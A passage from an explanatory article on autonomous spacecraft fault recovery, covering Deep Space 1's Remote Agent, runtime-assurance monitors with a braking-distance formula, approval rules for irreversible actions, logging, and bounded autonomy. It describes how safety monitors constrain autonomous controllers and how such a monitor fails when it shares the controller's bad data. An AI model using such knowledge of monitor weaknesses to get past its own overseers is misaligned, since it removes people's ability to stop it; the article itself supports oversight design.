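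The researchers tested only false joint positions, not seized motors, broken cables or radiation damage. MONSID could not distinguish a bent arm from a faulty camera measurement, because both produce the same mismatch. Recalibration relied on the camera, so if the camera had slipped, the software might have wrongly recalibrated a healthy arm.

Computing power is another obstacle. The system needed a laptop graphics card and 8 GB of memory, which is far more memory than the Perseverance rover's main computer has. Touma and colleagues acknowledge that even on this hardware, the language models were difficult to run alongside everything else.

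### Restored function and physical repair

None of these machines repaired a broken part. Bongard's robot walked without the missing piece of its leg, and the arm at JPL compensated for a wrist that was still out of position. Voyager 1 used spare thrusters that its designers had given it. After the spacecraft briefly fell silent in October 2026, JPL reported that one group of thrusters had gone offline and that the backups had switched on automatically.

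Deep Space 1 later had a real failure when its star sensor stopped working. Engineers on Earth reprogrammed its science camera to do the sensor's job. This was more inventive than any of Remote Agent's recoveries, because the camera's designers had not intended it for that use.

The mission also came close to a physical repair. Early in the flight, the ion engine stopped after 4.5 minutes because debris had short-circuited it. Repeated restarts eventually helped clear the debris, partly by burning it away with electric arcs. This worked because the engine was only blocked. To replace a broken part, a spacecraft would need a spare, tools and an arm that could reach it.

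### Runtime assurance

A machine that can change its own plan can also make a fault worse, and nobody on Earth may be able to stop it in time. Testing cannot rule this out. During the planned two-day run, Remote Agent might have had to make a new plan at any of 172,800 seconds. The team identified 25 moments at which the right plan would change and ran 88 tests around them. They found the planner would fail to find a plan at about 0.5% of the possible times.

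Runtime assurance lets engineers use a complex controller without proving that it is always right. A simple monitor checks each action before the machine carries it out. If the action could leave the machine unable to reach safety, the monitor blocks it and hands control to a simple backup. Engineers have to verify only the monitor and the backup, which can be short programs.

For a rover driving towards a cliff, the monitor might allow the controller to continue at its current speed only if

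$$d - e > vT + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Here d is the measured distance to the edge, e is the largest likely error in that measurement, v is the speed, T is the time until the next check, and a is the braking rate. With a speed of 1 m/s, a check every half-second, braking at 0.5 m/s² and an error of up to 0.3 m, the monitor has to step in when d falls to 1.8 m, whatever the controller's reason for heading there.

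Deep Space 1 had a similar arrangement. Its ordinary fault protection could switch off Remote Agent with a single command, as could controllers on Earth. Engineers set Remote Agent to respond to faults slightly sooner than fault protection did, so it had the first chance to fix them. If it took too long, fault protection would shut it down and deal with the problem. During the deadlock, controllers stepped in before fault protection did.

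*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) discusses similar safeguards for AI in power grids, transport and other infrastructure. It cites international guidance on surrounding AI-controlled equipment with safety functions that do not use AI, and notes that the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have, where relevant, built-in limits they cannot override.

A monitor can fail if it relies on the same bad data as the controller. On Schiaparelli, a monitor that used the lander's altitude estimate would have allowed the lander to release its parachute. Runtime assurance also requires a safe alternative. A rover can brake, but a lander cannot stop halfway down, so its monitor can only choose the less dangerous of two actions.

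### Which actions should people approve?

A distant machine cannot ask permission for everything, but it can ask before doing something irreversible if there is time. The best rule depends on whether people could undo the action and whether the action can wait.

| | The action can wait | The action cannot wait |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Announce it, and go ahead unless someone objects | Act at once and report it |
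| Irreversible | Wait for approval | Act only under conditions that people approved in advance |

Suppose a spacecraft has a leaking fuel tank and a valve that can seal it off permanently. If the leak won't matter for weeks, the spacecraft should wait for engineers' permission to close the valve. If the leak would empty the tank in an hour, engineers should have authorised the spacecraft in advance to close the valve, perhaps only if two separate pressure sensors detect the leak.

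A machine that announces an action and waits for objections gives people a delayed veto, provided it waits long enough for an objection to arrive. Even if the orbiter in the earlier Mars example were in view of Earth, a veto would take 4 hours 24 minutes to reach it. With a two-hour wait, people would appear to have a veto but could never use it. Silence might also mean that the announcement never reached Earth, which is a good reason to require explicit approval for anything irreversible.

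Changes to a machine's own software need special care. The managers of Deep Space 1 preferred a known error to a fix that had not been tested enough. A machine that rewrites its own code should have to meet a similar standard and keep the old version in case it needs to go back.

The machine should also keep a log of its readings, its diagnosis and the reasons for each action. Remote Agent's reports averaged only 10 bits per second, but from them the team could quickly tell that it was still running and had stopped following its plan. The machine should send the most important entries as it goes, because a log stored on board may be lost in a crash. Each message should make sense by itself. Some of Remote Agent's messages depended on earlier ones, so when messages went missing, a display on the ground showed the wrong progress.

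### Can people set the right limits in advance?

Sharma and Pursiainen argue for bounded autonomy, in which AI acts freely only within limits that people set. They say AI can handle the kinds of variation it was designed for, but may freeze, repeat an old response or behave erratically when something truly new happens. They would therefore automate tasks that are too fast for people, such as balancing an electricity grid within milliseconds, and let people take charge in an unexpected crisis.

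This is sensible for a power grid, where people are available. But a fault on a distant spacecraft can be both unexpected and too fast for people to respond to, so the spacecraft has only the human judgement that engineers built in beforehand. The strongest objection to bounded autonomy is that engineers who did not foresee a fault probably did not foresee which limits would get in the way of fixing it.

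The asteroid probe NEAR shows that limits can both cause and prevent trouble. One limit, set too low, stopped its engine burn. But NEAR probably wasted most of the lost fuel after a safeguard had removed another limit, which controlled how long its thrusters could fire. A fixed cap on fuel use might have saved most of that fuel, even though nobody had predicted that sequence of faults.

The cap would have helped because it limited the damage without specifying the repair. Limits of this kind are more likely to suit an unforeseen fault. Under the rule "Use no more than 5 kg of fuel before contacting Earth", a spacecraft can try almost any repair that needs little fuel. The rule "use only the backup thrusters" is useless if the backups have failed. A rule that reserved the science camera for science would have ruled out the repair that saved Deep Space 1.

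Engineers can also widen a machine's authority in stages. Cassini's command-loss timer worked roughly this way, trying more drastic changes the longer it went without a command from Earth. A similar rule could let a spacecraft use more fuel or try less familiar repairs after several days without contact. Remote Agent could run at several levels of independence, from carrying out a fixed list of commands to making its own plans. *LLMSat* (Maranto, 2024) tested language models as controllers of a simulated spacecraft. The models of the time planned poorly as missions became more complex, but limiting what they controlled helped.

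Even well-chosen limits will sometimes rule out the only repair that would have worked. How strict the limits should be depends on what else the machine could harm. If an uncrewed probe near Neptune is about to be lost anyway, a risky repair endangers little except the probe, so engineers can reasonably let it try almost anything. A drone over a town should have much stricter limits, even if the owner sometimes loses the aircraft as a result.
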